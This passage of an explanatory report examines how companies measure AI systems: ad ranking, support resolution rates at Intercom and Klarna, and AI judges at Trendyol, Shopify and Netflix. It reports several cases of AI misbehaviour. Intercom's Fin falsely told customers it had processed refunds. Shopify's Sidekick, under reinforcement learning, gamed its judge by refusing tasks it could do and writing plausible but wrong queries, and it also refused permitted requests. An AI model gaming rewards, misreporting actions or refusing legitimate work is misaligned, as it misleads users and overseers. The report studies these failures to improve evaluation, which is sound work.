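The text the ranking model ranked first finished 43rd out of 50, so an advertiser who relied on the model alone would have run one of the worst texts. Lee and colleagues argue that the model only has to get some good texts into the test, and note that its top 30 included five of the six texts that beat the best human one. This is weak evidence, because 30 texts picked at random from the 50 would include at least five of those six about 22% of the time.

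AI also wrote 40 of the 50 texts, so even if AI and human texts were equally good, the top six would all be AI texts about 24% of the time. The repeated large leads make luck a less likely explanation, but they partly come from trying many texts. For an advertiser this hardly matters, because AI makes extra texts cheap. Meta has started to sell the same combination of generation and testing. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*, reports that selected advertisers can now generate new ads from what has worked for them before and test them in one place.

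Small advertisers can benefit too if they test very different texts. The number of views needed falls with the square of the difference in click-through rate, so detecting a rise from 3.1% to 4.5% takes about 2,900 views per text. In a week, the headphone shop could show five texts 4,000 times each, with one about the price, another about the warranty and so on. That would be enough to detect a 45% relative difference between any two of them, but with ten possible pairs, a false alarm is more likely than in a single comparison. The shop should run the apparent winner against its old ad for another week before switching.

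## Customer service: deciding when a problem counts as solved

The resolution rate, the share of conversations in which an AI agent solves the customer's problem, is reported like any other outcome metric, but it depends on a judgment about what counts as solved. Unlike a click on Facebook, a solved problem leaves no event for the company to record. A customer who reads an answer and closes the chat may be satisfied or may have given up, and the company has to choose which to assume.

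### How Intercom counts a resolution

Intercom sells Fin, an AI agent that answers support questions for other companies. The company renamed itself Fin before Salesforce bought it in September (Salesforce, 2026). It charges $0.99 per resolution, and its pricing rules define two kinds. A resolution is confirmed when the customer indicates that the agent's last answer helped, for example by typing "Ok thanks". It is assumed when the customer receives an answer and leaves without asking for more help; 24 hours without a reply is enough.

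If a customer leaves after Fin gives an answer, Intercom counts the conversation as an assumed resolution and charges for it, even if the customer was frustrated with the answer. Intercom doesn't charge if Fin detects the frustration and hands the conversation to a person, or if Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer never replied. An annoyed customer who leaves in silence therefore counts as a success only if Fin's last message was an answer.

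Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* describes a case in which a customer asks for a person, but the company has set Fin to collect some information first, and the customer leaves without giving it. Intercom still counts the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

Intercom corrects some mistakes by deducting the resolution if a customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period. But a forum post, *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), points out that this misses people who email or phone instead. Intercom also counts a resolution when staff spot a wrong answer and correct it before the customer asks for a person. Another Intercom customer, bosbeest, complained about this in *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*. Intercom had told its customers at an event that it wouldn't charge for these conversations,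 but withdrew that statement in a later thread, bosbeest's *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*.

It is reasonable for Intercom to assume some resolutions, because many people just close the window once their problem is solved. Other sellers use different conditions. Zendesk, according to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, waits for 72 hours of inactivity and has an AI check that the response was relevant, so a buyer can't compare the two companies' resolution rates directly.

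### One thousand conversations

Suppose the headphone shop's AI agent answers 1,000 customers. Of these, 250 ask for a person or reply that the answer didn't help, 200 say it helped, and 550 leave without replying. Within a week, 120 of the other 750 customers contact the shop again about the same problem. Of those 120, 110 had left without replying, and 40 of them reopen the chat while 70 email or phone. The other ten had said the answer helped, and they also email or phone.

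| What the shop counts as solved | Conversations | Resolution rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every customer who didn't ask for more help | 750 | 75% |
| The same, minus those who reopened the chat | 710 | 71% |
| The same, minus everyone who returned within a week | 630 | 63% |
| Only customers who said it helped and didn't return | 190 | 19% |

The AI's answers are the same in every row. The second row is close to Intercom's rule. If everyone who returned still had a problem, the true resolution rate is between 19% and 63%, depending on how many of the 440 customers who neither confirmed nor came back had their problem solved.

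The shop can narrow this down by having staff read a random sample of 100 of those 440 conversations and check the order records. If the AI solved 75 of the 100 problems, it probably solved about 330 of the 440. The overall rate would then be (190 + 330) / 1,000 = 52%, give or take about four percentage points. At $0.99 for each of the 710 resolutions in the second row, the shop would pay about $703, or $1.35 for each problem the AI really solved.

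### Testing changes by resolution rate

Intercom uses the resolution rate as the main metric in its A/B tests. Before real customers see a change, the company replays a few thousand past conversations through the old and new versions, and AI judges check the answers, according to Fin's guide to testing AI agents. The A/B test also tracks confirmed resolutions, negative feedback, satisfaction and hallucinations (claims that the company's sources don't support).

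The other checks matter because a false answer can look like a resolution. In 2024, Intercom tried giving Fin the whole conversation instead of a summary, and Fin began telling customers that it had processed their refunds, though it couldn't process refunds at the time. A customer who believes this has no reason to ask for more help. An AI judge caught the problem, and Intercom spent about two months fixing it before release.

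Intercom also acknowledges that it could raise the rate by making a person harder to reach. If the headphone shop hid the button for contacting staff, and 60 of the 250 customers who would have asked for help gave up, the rate in the first row would rise from 75% to 81% even though the AI had solved no more problems. Intercom says it has held back changes that clearly raised the rate because judges found other faults, such as worse handovers to staff. But it also has a rule never to knowingly release a change that lowers the rate, which could block a version that sends customers to a person sooner, even when they need that help.

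The resolution rate can change even when the answers stay the same. In *Slower Feels Smarter?*, Tabacof (2025) reports that Intercom randomly delayed Fin's replies by 5 to 20 seconds in 10% of conversations. The delays raised the resolution rate by up to two percentage points, mostly through assumed resolutions. Tabacof had expected this, since some people leave while they wait, and an answer counts as delivered even if nobody reads it.

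Confirmed resolutions also rose, by 0.4 points at the longer delays, which Tabacof had not expected. Intercom's best explanation was that people value an answer more when it seems to have taken effort. Satisfaction scores did not clearly change. Intercom made Fin faster anyway, and now accounts for response speed when it interprets other tests.

Even when a customer confirms that a problem is solved, a person or model has to interpret the reply. Intercom's *Was that helpful?* (2025) compared two of the company's classifiers with a stronger AI judge on 5,000 replies. Each classifier missed about 23% of the replies that the judge labelled negative. In one case, Fin explained that only staff could unlock a customer's card and asked if that was what the customer was looking for. The customer answered "Yes please" to accept help from a person, but one classifier recorded positive feedback. Intercom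 notes that such errors can lead it to charge for failures. The 23% is an estimate, since the judge could also be wrong.

### Training on resolutions

Intercom now trains its own models on this kind of data. VentureBeat reported in March 2026 that the company built Fin Apex 1.0 using reinforcement learning on real resolution outcomes. The model resolved 73.1% of issues, compared with 71.1% for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The successor to Apex 1.0 achieves 8.6% more confirmed resolutions and 16.5% fewer hallucinations, according to Fin's model page. Other parts of the system learn from AI judgments instead. For example, Fin trained its help-article ranking model on 400,000 customer questions with labels from a language model.

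The results of training on resolutions depend on which ones earn a reward. In the headphone shop's second row, 190 of the 710 "resolved" conversations left the problem unsolved, so 27% of the positive labels would be wrong. Random errors in Meta's click data partly cancel out over millions of pairs, but many of the shop's errors have a common cause, which is that customers leave after an answer discourages or falsely reassures them. A model trained on these labels could learn to write more such answers.

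Rewarding only confirmed resolutions would avoid this, but it would create another bias, against correct refusals, because customers seldom confirm those as resolutions. The shop could instead count a silent case as a success only if the customer doesn't contact it again through any channel and a separate check finds the answer accurate.

Intercom's figures also need some caution because the company defines what counts as a resolution, counts the resolutions and earns money from each one. Like Cursor, though, it has published some unflattering results, such as the delay experiment. It reports that Fin's resolution rate rose from around 30% in early 2023 to 76%, while customer satisfaction rose from 57% to 75%. If Fin had merely become better at getting rid of customers, satisfaction should have fallen, provided that the survey respondents were typical.

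### What satisfaction surveys miss

Support desks usually send a short survey after a conversation ends, but the customers who answer may not be typical. Fin estimates that these surveys cover less than 10% of customers' experience. Intercom sells an alternative called the CX Score, for which an AI judge grades each conversation from 1 to 5. Intercom's *How to measure the customer experience as AI scales* puts the score's coverage at roughly five times that of surveys.

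Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT* reports that conversations with a completed survey had a 13% higher CX Score than those without one, and concludes that satisfied customers are more likely to respond. The headphone shop's thumbs ratings showed the opposite pattern.

The AI judge also scored Fin's conversations higher than customers did. Intercom's explanation is that people tend to rate bots harshly, but the judge may also miss faults that customers notice. Separating these explanations requires comparing the judge's scores with the reasons customers give for theirs.

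### Trendyol's customers and four AI judges

Trendyol, Türkiye's largest online marketplace, published such a comparison in *Whom to Trust?* (Türkmen and Keleş, 2026). The company's shopping assistant answers a question by finding similar past questions and writing a reply from the sellers' earlier answers. Trendyol used three kinds of evidence to analyse about 150,000 real interactions.

First, customers gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and dissatisfied customers could also choose one of four reasons. Second, AI judges predicted whether the customer was satisfied and, if not, chose from the same reasons. The judges saw the question, the reply, the assistant's instructions, the past answers it had retrieved and ten worked examples. Third, a language model classified each interaction by features such as its topic and whether the retrieved answers were relevant, so that the researchers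 could see where satisfaction was lower. Satisfaction was 77.9% for questions about products but 64.9% for questions about sellers, where the right answer, such as a delivery time, depends on the seller.

The last four columns show how each rater's reasons for dissatisfaction divide up:

| | Satisfied | Kappa with customers | Incomplete | Misleading or incorrect | Unclear | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
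| Customers | 77.2% | – | 62.3% | 14.2% | 15.7% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 0.15 | 37.4% | 62.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 76.3% | 0.23 | 45.1% | 52.9% | 0.3% | 1.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.6% | 0.20 | 45.7% | 52.8% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 78.7% | 0.27 | 59.1% | 39.2% | 0.8% | 0.9% |

The judges agreed with individual customers between 64.5% and 75.0% of the time, less than the 77.2% that a judge would have reached by always predicting satisfaction. Comparing average satisfaction rates would miss this weakness. o4-mini's predicted rate was within a percentage point of the customers' rate, but the published figures imply that it identified only about 42% of the replies that customers disliked. The rates were still close because the number of disliked replies it missed was similar to the number of liked replies it rejected.

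Customers called the reply unclear or irrelevant in 23.5% of their complaints, but no judge did so in more than 2.1%. The judges also complained less often about missing information and far more often about incorrect information. Each row covers only the replies that rater disliked, so these shares don't show how the judges labelled the same conversations. Still, a company that used the judges to decide what to fix would work mainly on accuracy, while most of its dissatisfied customers wanted fuller answers. Customers were satisfied with 80.3% of short replies and 66.6% of long ones, but GPT-4o's satisfaction rates for the two groups were almost the same.

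Customers also make mistakes, because they can't see the answers the assistant retrieved. When those answers had little to do with the question, 61.1% of customers were satisfied, while the judges' satisfaction rates ranged from 35.4% to 53.4%. Türkmen and Keleş consider the customers unreliable in these cases.

Some of the disagreement comes from the judges' instructions. Trendyol told them to reward the assistant for answering "I don't know" to requests it can't carry out, such as sending the red version. For commands like this, Claude 4 Sonnet predicted satisfaction 87.9% of the time, but only 73.7% of customers were satisfied. The judge was applying the company's standard for a good reply, which is useful but different from predicting what the customer will think.

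Türkmen and Keleş recommend combining customer feedback with votes from several judges. Voting should reduce the effect of one model's quirks, but it can't correct a fault that all four judges share, such as failing to notice unclear replies. A company could ask a judge about clarity separately, without showing it the retrieved answers, and test it on replies that customers had called unclear. The study covers one Turkish-language system, its ratings come only from customers who chose to give them, and newer models may do better.

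### Klarna's changing account

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge support quality from a few averages. In February 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. It said customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes instead of 11, repeat inquiries fell by 25%, and satisfaction was on par with that for human agents. Klarna also said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff (Fortune, 2024).

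An AI can match human agents' customer satisfaction while giving worse service if it gets easier questions. Suppose human agents satisfy 90% of customers with easy questions and 60% of those with hard ones. If half their questions are hard, their average is 75%. An AI that answers only easy questions and satisfies 75% of those customers would match that average but score 15 points below human agents on easy questions. Easier questions could also reduce repeat inquiries, and customers who give up quickly can shorten the average time.

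In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when organising its support, and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He promised that customers could always reach a person. According to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, Klarna was also testing a remote workforce that it hoped would replace a few thousand outsourced agents.

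Many news outlets presented this as a retreat from AI. CX Dive called it a drastic change, and Gizmodo wrote that the AI was doing the work of "700 really bad agents". Klarna had made neither claim. Its spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company was still "AI-first", and Siemiatkowski told Big Technology that the headlines were wrong and the AI was handling about 1.3 million requests a month. The quotation about lower quality doesn't show how much of the problem came from the AI and how much from outsourced support.

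Klarna's 2025 figures don't settle the matter either. A spokesperson told CX Dive that the AI still handled two-thirds of inquiries, that repeat issues had fallen by 25% since launch and that response times had improved by 82%. The drop from 11 minutes to 2 reported in 2024 is also 82%, so these may be the 2024 results repeated rather than new measurements.

By February 2026, CX Dive reported, Klarna had settled on using AI to answer easy questions and offering human help as a "VIP experience", with some agents recruited from its own customers. *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Siemiatkowski described these agents' satisfaction scores as "through the roof", but this is hard to assess without a figure. In November, *From returns to restaurant bookings* (Klarna, 2026) announced a personal shopping assistant that also helps with returns. The assistant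 is separate from the support chatbot, so its launch is little evidence of the quality of Klarna's support.

### Measures that would catch the errors

A support desk can find many of the failures that a resolution rate hides by checking records it already has:

| Error | Measure that would catch it |
|---|---|
| A customer gives up in silence | Staff audit of a random sample of silent cases |
| A customer returns by phone or email | Repeat contacts, matched by customer and order across all channels |
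| The AI promises a refund that never arrives | Refunds promised compared with refunds paid |
| The AI gives away refunds to end conversations | Refund spending per conversation, checked against policy |
| A customer believes a wrong answer | Audit against the order and policy, then later complaints and returns |
| A customer can't reach a person | Complaints, and the time from first request to a person's reply |
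| A customer dislikes a correct refusal | Staff audit of cases with negative feedback |

Repeat contacts can overstate or understate how many problems remain unsolved. A customer may return with an unrelated question, so someone has to check whether the problem is the same. A customer who has stopped buying from the shop won't contact it again, so repeat contacts can fall because the service has become worse. A week is also too short if the shop has promised a repair that takes three weeks.

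Complaints arrive late and in small numbers. If only 2% of customers with an unsolved problem complain, the 480 unsolved cases in the shop's 1,000 conversations would produce about ten complaints, too few to compare two versions of the AI. Complaints are more useful for finding a type of error that nobody thought to look for.

The audit of silent cases covers the largest gap. At five minutes each, one employee can review 100 conversations in just over a working day. The auditor needs the order history and the shop's policy as well as the chat, because a false promise of a refund can read exactly like a real one.

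## An AI judge matched to staff judgments: Shopify's Sidekick

An employee can audit about 100 support conversations in a day, so a company with many thousands needs a faster way to apply its staff's standards. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, built AI judges that imitate its product experts to grade Sidekick, an assistant that merchants can ask to analyse sales, write product descriptions or find their customers in Toronto. McNamara, Lafferty and Garner presented the work in a July 2025 conference talk, *Building Production Ready Agentic Systems*, and Shopify also published a written account.

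### Labelling real conversations

Shopify moved away from hand-picked test examples, which cover only the situations staff expect. It built its reference set from a sample of real conversations, and at least three product experts labelled each one on several criteria. According to ZenML's *Building and Evaluating Sidekick* (2026), a summary of a Shopify talk, five experts labelled about 200 conversations at first. They graded safety, whether the merchant achieved their goal, whether the answer was based on real information, and how the merchant would feel.

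The experts scored conversations from the merchant's point of view, regardless of what Sidekick could do. A merchant who asks for a missing feature and gets an honest refusal is still disappointed, so the conversation gets a low score for sentiment. These scores show Shopify which features to add, but a low one doesn't always mean the model responded badly.

In a 2026 post, Shopify recommends testing the rubric before labelling many conversations. Two of the best experts grade 25 random conversations without seeing each other's scores. If their Cohen's kappa is only around 0.2, the rubric is ambiguous and they should rewrite it. With only 25 conversations, the margin of error on kappa is roughly 0.3 either way, so the test can identify a very poor rubric but can't show which of two reasonable ones is better. Shopify also asks graders to explain every score, because the reasons help it improve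 the judge's instructions.

### How close the judge came

The experts' kappa with one another was 0.69, which became the target for the judge. The first judge scored 0.02, barely better than chance. Shopify raised this to 0.61 by repeatedly changing the judge's instructions. It later automated this with programs that use explanations of a judge's mistakes to propose new instructions.

Converting kappa into error rates makes the remaining gap easier to interpret. Suppose half the conversations deserve a pass, raters make independent mistakes, and each rater is equally accurate on good and bad conversations. If one rater is right with probability p and another with probability q, then:

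kappa = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

A kappa of 0.69 between experts means that each is right about 91.5% of the time. A judge with a kappa of 0.61 against individual experts is right about 87% of the time, so it makes about 13 mistakes per 100 conversations, compared with an expert's eight or nine. But Shopify doesn't say whether it compared the judge with individual experts or with their combined verdict. If it used the majority verdict of three such experts, which is right about 98% of the time, a kappa of 0.61 means the judge is right only about 82% of the time. A "near-human" judge could therefore make one and a half times to twice as many mistakes as an expert.

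Shopify also doesn't say whether it measured the 0.61 on the same conversations it used to revise the instructions. If it did, the judge may do worse on others.

### The substitution test

Shopify also checks whether people can tell the judge from an expert. For each conversation, it randomly puts either the judge or another person on the panel of graders. If people find it hard to tell which panels include the judge, Shopify considers the judge trustworthy.

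This test can reveal strange grading that an average hides, but a judge can easily pass a small test. Suppose observers guess which of 20 panels include the AI. They need at least 15 correct guesses to show they are doing better than chance. Observers who are right 65% of the time would reach 15 in only about a quarter of such tests, so the judge would usually pass even though people can partly recognise it.

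*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces the observers with a calculation. It draws three human labels for each item, swaps one at random for the judge's label, and compares agreement among the three labels before and after the swap. The test repeats this on many random samples of the items, and the judge passes if we can be confident that it increases disagreement by no more than 10%.

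Shopify's judge would probably fail this test on the published figures. The experts' disagreement is 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, so the panel's agreement may fall by a tenth of that, 0.031, to about 0.66. Replacing one of three people with the judge changes two of the three pairs, so average agreement falls to (0.69 + 0.61 + 0.61) / 3 ≈ 0.64. To pass, the judge would need a kappa of at least 0.64 with individual experts, and somewhat more to allow for chance. This calculation is approximate because Omar and colleagues use a slightly different measure of agreement.

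They tested 18 models on 20 datasets. Models passed in 35% of cases with standard instructions to reason step by step, and in 47% with the best instructions for each model. The result depended mostly on the task. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set of persuasiveness ratings. Agreement among people on that set was 0.31, and replacing one person with a model lowered it to between 0.01 and 0.18. A company that wants to grade advertisements therefore can't assume that a judge that works for support replies will also work for ads.

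Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement between people is at least 0.2, because in simulations a judge that answered at random could pass when agreement was below 0.1.

### Whether experts' agreement is a ceiling

A judge can agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other, as the HealthBench data also suggested. Shopify nevertheless called human agreement the "theoretical maximum" for a judge in its 2025 account, and still called it "the judge's ceiling" in its 2026 post. In the example above, a perfect judge would have a kappa of 0.83 with each expert, compared with 0.69 between two experts. Against the majority verdict of three experts, it would score 0.96.

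Real judges sometimes exceed it. Models passed Omar and colleagues' test with standard instructions in 71 cases, and in 49 of those the panel agreed more after the swap. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) reports an average kappa of 0.801 between people and 0.806 for GPT-4.5. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a study in which models scored 67% on a measure of accuracy and people scored 57%.

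However, some AI judges seem to agree with people more than people agree with one another because the comparison is unfair. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines AI judges of software work, including commit messages, the notes in which programmers describe a change. On messages whose explanations people rated very differently, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63, while people's agreement with one another was 0.40. But a median is steadier than any one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with. When the researchers compared each person with the median of the others, agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead was small enough to be due to chance.

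Across all items, the best AI judges from three earlier studies scored below people on this fairer comparison, although the difference for code readability could have been due to chance. Newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better.

The experts' 0.69 is therefore a useful reference point, but reaching it is not a reason for Shopify to stop improving a judge. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a fairer target. The test leaves out one person at a time and compares how well the judge and that person agree with the rest. It requires at least three people and 50 to 100 examples. Even a judge that wins this comparison can only reflect what the experts have in common, including any fault they all overlook.

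### Turning the judge's scores into rewards

Shopify next used its judges to train models for particular skills. One is customer segmentation, in which the model turns a merchant's request into a query, a formal instruction for finding the matching customers. Software can check whether a query is valid but not whether it finds the customers the merchant meant, so Shopify combined rule-based checks with the judges' scores in what it calls "N-Stage Gated Rewards". The rules check the query's syntax and whether it fits the database's structure, and the judges assess its meaning. Because the stages are gated, a response has to pass one before it can earn any reward from the next. A fluent but unusable answer therefore can't make up for its faults with points earned elsewhere, as it could if a rubric simply added up points.

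The training method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to the same request, and the training program compares each response's reward with the group's average. If four responses score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, so the program makes the first response more probable and the last one less probable, and the middle two have little effect. The average serves as the expected score for that request, so developers don't need to train a second model to estimate it. But if all four responses get the same score, the model learns nothing from the comparison, whether the responses are good or bad.

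### Three ways to fool the checks

According to ZenML, measured accuracy jumped from 79% to 99% during this training. The team found that suspicious and read the outputs. The model had learned several ways to get high scores without doing the tasks.

Sidekick sometimes explained why it couldn't help instead of attempting a difficult task. For instance, when asked to write text to help a product appear in search results, it replied that it didn't support this, although it did. The judge gave the refusal a high score, so refusing brought a higher score than attempting a task the model would probably fail. Cursor's Composer asked needless questions for a similar reason.

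The model also misused customer tags, which are labels that merchants can write freely. Asked to "segment customers with status enabled", it should have produced this query:

`customer_account_status = 'ENABLED'`

Instead, it learned to write this one:

`customer_tags CONTAINS 'enabled'`

The second query is valid and contains the merchant's word, but it finds customers whom the merchant has tagged "enabled", and that tag may have nothing to do with the status of their accounts. Since a tag can contain almost anything, the model could use one in place of nearly any field it might get wrong.

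Finally, the model invented identifiers and used values that a field doesn't allow. Stricter rules can catch these errors by looking up each identifier and value, but not the tag query, which the database accepts. Shopify therefore also had to teach the judge to recognise the wrong field.

### What the repairs achieved

Shopify updated both the rule-based checks and the judges. Syntax validation accuracy rose from about 93% to 99%, and the judges' average correlation with people rose from 0.66 to 0.75. If this is the usual Pearson correlation, the judges' scores accounted for about 44% of the variation in human scores before the update and about 56% after, so a model could still exploit many differences between the two.

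After these repairs, the quality of whole conversations matched that of Shopify's supervised baseline, a model trained to imitate good examples. Shopify presents this as its most important result, but reinforcement learning produced no reported gain over this simpler method. The baseline may already have been close to the best this model could do, or the judges may have been too inaccurate to guide further improvement. Shopify gives no figures for either model, so a small difference may also have gone undetected.

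Shopify can still use the judges to test any version of Sidekick. But a company that has good examples should first train a model to imitate them, then have experts compare it blind with a version that has also had reinforcement learning. If the experts don't prefer the second version, the company doesn't need to maintain a reward that the model keeps learning to exploit.

Shopify has since reported better results from combining the two methods. Its 2026 post describes a smaller model that answers merchants' questions by querying their store data. Trained first by imitation and then with GRPO, the model outperformed the large general-purpose model Shopify had previously used, at an estimated 96% lower serving cost. McNamara, Mazza-Anthony and Sun made a similar claim in their July 2026 talk *Model Optimization Flywheel*. Neither source shows how much GRPO improved on imitation alone, so the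 2025 result remains Shopify's clearest comparison of the two.

### Toloka's annotators

Shopify now searches real traffic for conversations that its judge scores low. Several strong models criticise each one, and another model combines their criticisms into one instruction for fixing the conversation. The system then replays the conversation with that instruction. If the judge passes the new version, it becomes training data. If not, people at Toloka, a data-labelling company, correct it.

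Toloka's annotators also help check the judges. They grade conversations without seeing the judge's verdicts, which might influence them. Shopify's staff review a sample of the annotators' labels and have the final say. Toloka reports that changing only the customer segmentation judge's instructions raised its accuracy, averaged across the types of verdict, from 75% to 89% in a month.

Toloka sells this service and published the result as a customer case study, without saying how many conversations it covers. It argues that the gain is genuine because the labelling was blind. Blind labelling stops annotators from copying the judge, but it doesn't show that the improved instructions work on conversations that weren't used to write them. Toloka's annotators also found that Sidekick still refused requests it could meet. In one case, it broke down transactions by location and payment type, then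 told the merchant to choose only one of the two.

Shopify had also faced the opposite problem, a model that couldn't refuse. Shopify explains in another post that it had trained the segmentation model on tens of thousands of successful queries. When a merchant asked for customers who are doctors, information Shopify doesn't record, the model wrote a query that found nobody. The merchant could easily conclude that no doctors shopped there.

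Toloka supplied about 600 ordinary examples and 602 refusals, but adding them to the old data helped little because similar requests had conflicting labels. Shopify then showed four AI judges some of Toloka's examples and had the judges relabel the full training data. It accepted a change only if all four gave the same verdict for consistent reasons. Each judge agreed with Toloka's labels at a kappa above 0.75, and training on the cleaned data raised the model's pass rate from 76.2% to 79.8%.

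The new model had a refusal accuracy of 86.3% and a false positive rate of 4.6%. This may mean that it refused 86.3% of impossible requests and 4.6% of possible ones. If so, and if 50 of every 1,000 requests are impossible, it would correctly refuse about 43 requests and wrongly refuse about 44, so about half its refusals would be mistakes.

Shopify's judges, like Trendyol's four, could all make the same mistakes. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with human raters on texts in Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58–66% as much as people agreed with one another. Most of this gap disappeared on the one criterion with a verifiable answer. Shopify's method is therefore safer for deciding whether its database stores occupations than for deciding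 whether a reply sounds friendly.

### What old agreement says about new outputs

A high kappa shows that a judge agrees with experts about the kinds of output in the reference set. Before training, little pushed Sidekick to use a customer tag in place of an account status, so the experts probably labeled few examples of this mistake. The judge could match the experts well on old conversations and still reward the mistake.

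A judge can also become less accurate as the outputs it scores change, even when nobody is training a model against it. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained judges on older, weaker models' answers to competition maths problems, then tested them on answers from newer, stronger models. Accuracy fell for every judge and training method. Shopify's judges follow written instructions instead of being trained this way, so they may lose less accuracy, but the company still has to check. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) corrected a judge's scores using one AI system's outputs. The correction also worked for three similar systems, but it produced scores that were too high for one they had told to be unhelpful. Their trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows how a correction can fail but doesn't measure how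 well any judge matches people.

Shopify trained a model to build automated workflows, such as sending an email when stock runs low, before it had any real conversations to learn from. On 300 handwritten test requests, the model matched the existing agent. When Shopify gave it 1% of real traffic, merchants switched on its workflows 35% less often. They were asking for things the tests had left out, such as changes to existing workflows. Shopify then adjusted an AI judge to match human labels on hundreds of conversations, used it to find the weak areas, and closed the gap in two weeks. It still monitors how often merchants switch on workflows in case the judge misses a decline.

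Shopify also tests its judges by making Sidekick worse on purpose. If a version is rude, for example, its safety score should drop. Shopify also reruns old A/B tests to see whether the judge picks the versions that did better with merchants. In some cases the judge disagreed with the live metric, and ZenML reports that the judge was right, because people were clicking on things that didn't serve the product's goals. These tests take little work, but deliberate faults cover only problems that staff have imagined, and few would have thought of replacing an account status with a tag.

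Experts therefore need to label fresh outputs from each major version, without seeing the judge's scores. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 examples are often enough for their test. Labeling that many would take three graders at the headphone shop about a day each. The graders should also read some of the replies that the judge scored highest, because if a model has learned to exploit the judge's errors, its mistakes will be among those replies.

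## An AI judge checked against writers and viewers: Netflix

An AI judge that agrees with a company's experts may still prefer text that doesn't help its customers. In two linked projects, Netflix has compared its judges with expert opinion and also looked at what viewers do. The judges in one project grade synopses, the short descriptions that help members choose what to watch, and those in the other grade one-sentence explanations of why Netflix recommends a title.

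Netflix hosts hundreds of thousands of synopses, usually several for each show. It uses language models to draft them, with writers and editors still involved, according to ZenML's *Automated Synopsis Generation Pipeline with Human-in-the-Loop Quality Control* (2025). *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Netflix TechBlog, 2026) describes the AI judges that grade these synopses on tone, clarity, precision and factual accuracy. The judges can find a bad synopsis weeks or months before the show appears, when there is no viewing data.

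### Getting the writers to agree

Netflix began with about 1,000 varied synopses. Three expert writers scored each one against the company's writing rubric and explained their scores. The writers often disagreed, so an AI judge that matched one writer's scores would have differed from another's.

The writers then practiced scoring in eight rounds of about 50 synopses each. After every round, Netflix used their disagreements to revise the scoring guidelines. It also let the writers consult past examples and search a list of common errors. By the end, they agreed about 80% of the time. Corrected for chance agreement, that is a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 if half the synopses pass, but 0.38 if 80% do.

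A smaller company might skip most of this work by relying on one person. Willison (2024) summarises advice from Hamel Husain, who prefers a single expert because several people's scores are harder to keep consistent. That suits a headphone shop where one support manager decides what counts as a good reply. But one person's labels can't show which verdicts other experts would dispute, and Netflix needs a standard that many writers can apply.

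### Two grades instead of four

The writers originally scored each criterion from 1 to 4. Switching to pass or fail was one of the changes that improved agreement, but part of such an improvement is arithmetic, because merging grades removes some disagreements without changing anyone's opinion. For example, two writers might grade 100 synopses, giving the same grade to 45, grades one step apart to another 45, and grades two steps apart to the last ten. If 3 and 4 count as a pass and the one-step differences are spread evenly, the writers still disagree on the 15 synopses that one graded 2 and the other graded 3, and on all ten with grades two steps apart. Agreement therefore rises from 45% to 75%.

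Kappa would also rise, from about 0.27 to 0.50 if the writers used all four grades equally often, because ordinary kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as a complete disagreement. A company should therefore choose a scale based on which differences would change what it does, not just on how much raters agree. Netflix mainly needs to know whether a synopsis needs fixing, and pass/fail labels are enough for that.

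A single pass/fail verdict can't separate an adequate synopsis from an excellent one, but scoring several criteria recovers some of that distinction. Four pass/fail verdicts give five possible totals, and Netflix combines its criteria into a weighted score when it studies viewing.

### Building the reference set

For the final reference set, several writers scored each synopsis. A language model then used the rubric to combine their scores into one label, and writers reviewed the cases with substantial disagreement. The resulting set has about 600 synopses, each with a pass/fail label and an explanation for every criterion.

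It is risky to let a model help decide labels that will be used to test another model. If two writers agree 80% of the time and make independent errors, each is right about 89% of the time, and three writers will split on about 30% of synopses. On those synopses, the model's interpretation of the rubric may decide the label unless a writer steps in. An AI judge with the same tendencies would then look more accurate than it is. A company can check for this by keeping the writers' original votes and also testing the judge against the majority vote.

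Netflix's judges agreed with the writers more than 85% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a single writer would match the majority verdict of three colleagues about 86% of the time. The judges therefore seem to be about as reliable as one writer.

With 600 examples, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about three percentage points. *Build an expert judge*, a guide from Google's Chrome for Developers, suggests having experts label only 30 to 50 samples and write a reason for each verdict. Fifty samples give a margin of about ten points, which is enough to find the worst faults in a judge's instructions but not to choose between two good judges. The guide also suggests having a model draft the labels for experts to verify. This saves time but makes it easy for a tired expert to approve a doubtful verdict. Blind labelling, as at Toloka, avoids this.

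A company also needs examples from each market it serves. sysdesign-wiki's *Netflix — Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that Netflix doesn't say whether the same judges work in languages other than English.

### A separate judge for each criterion

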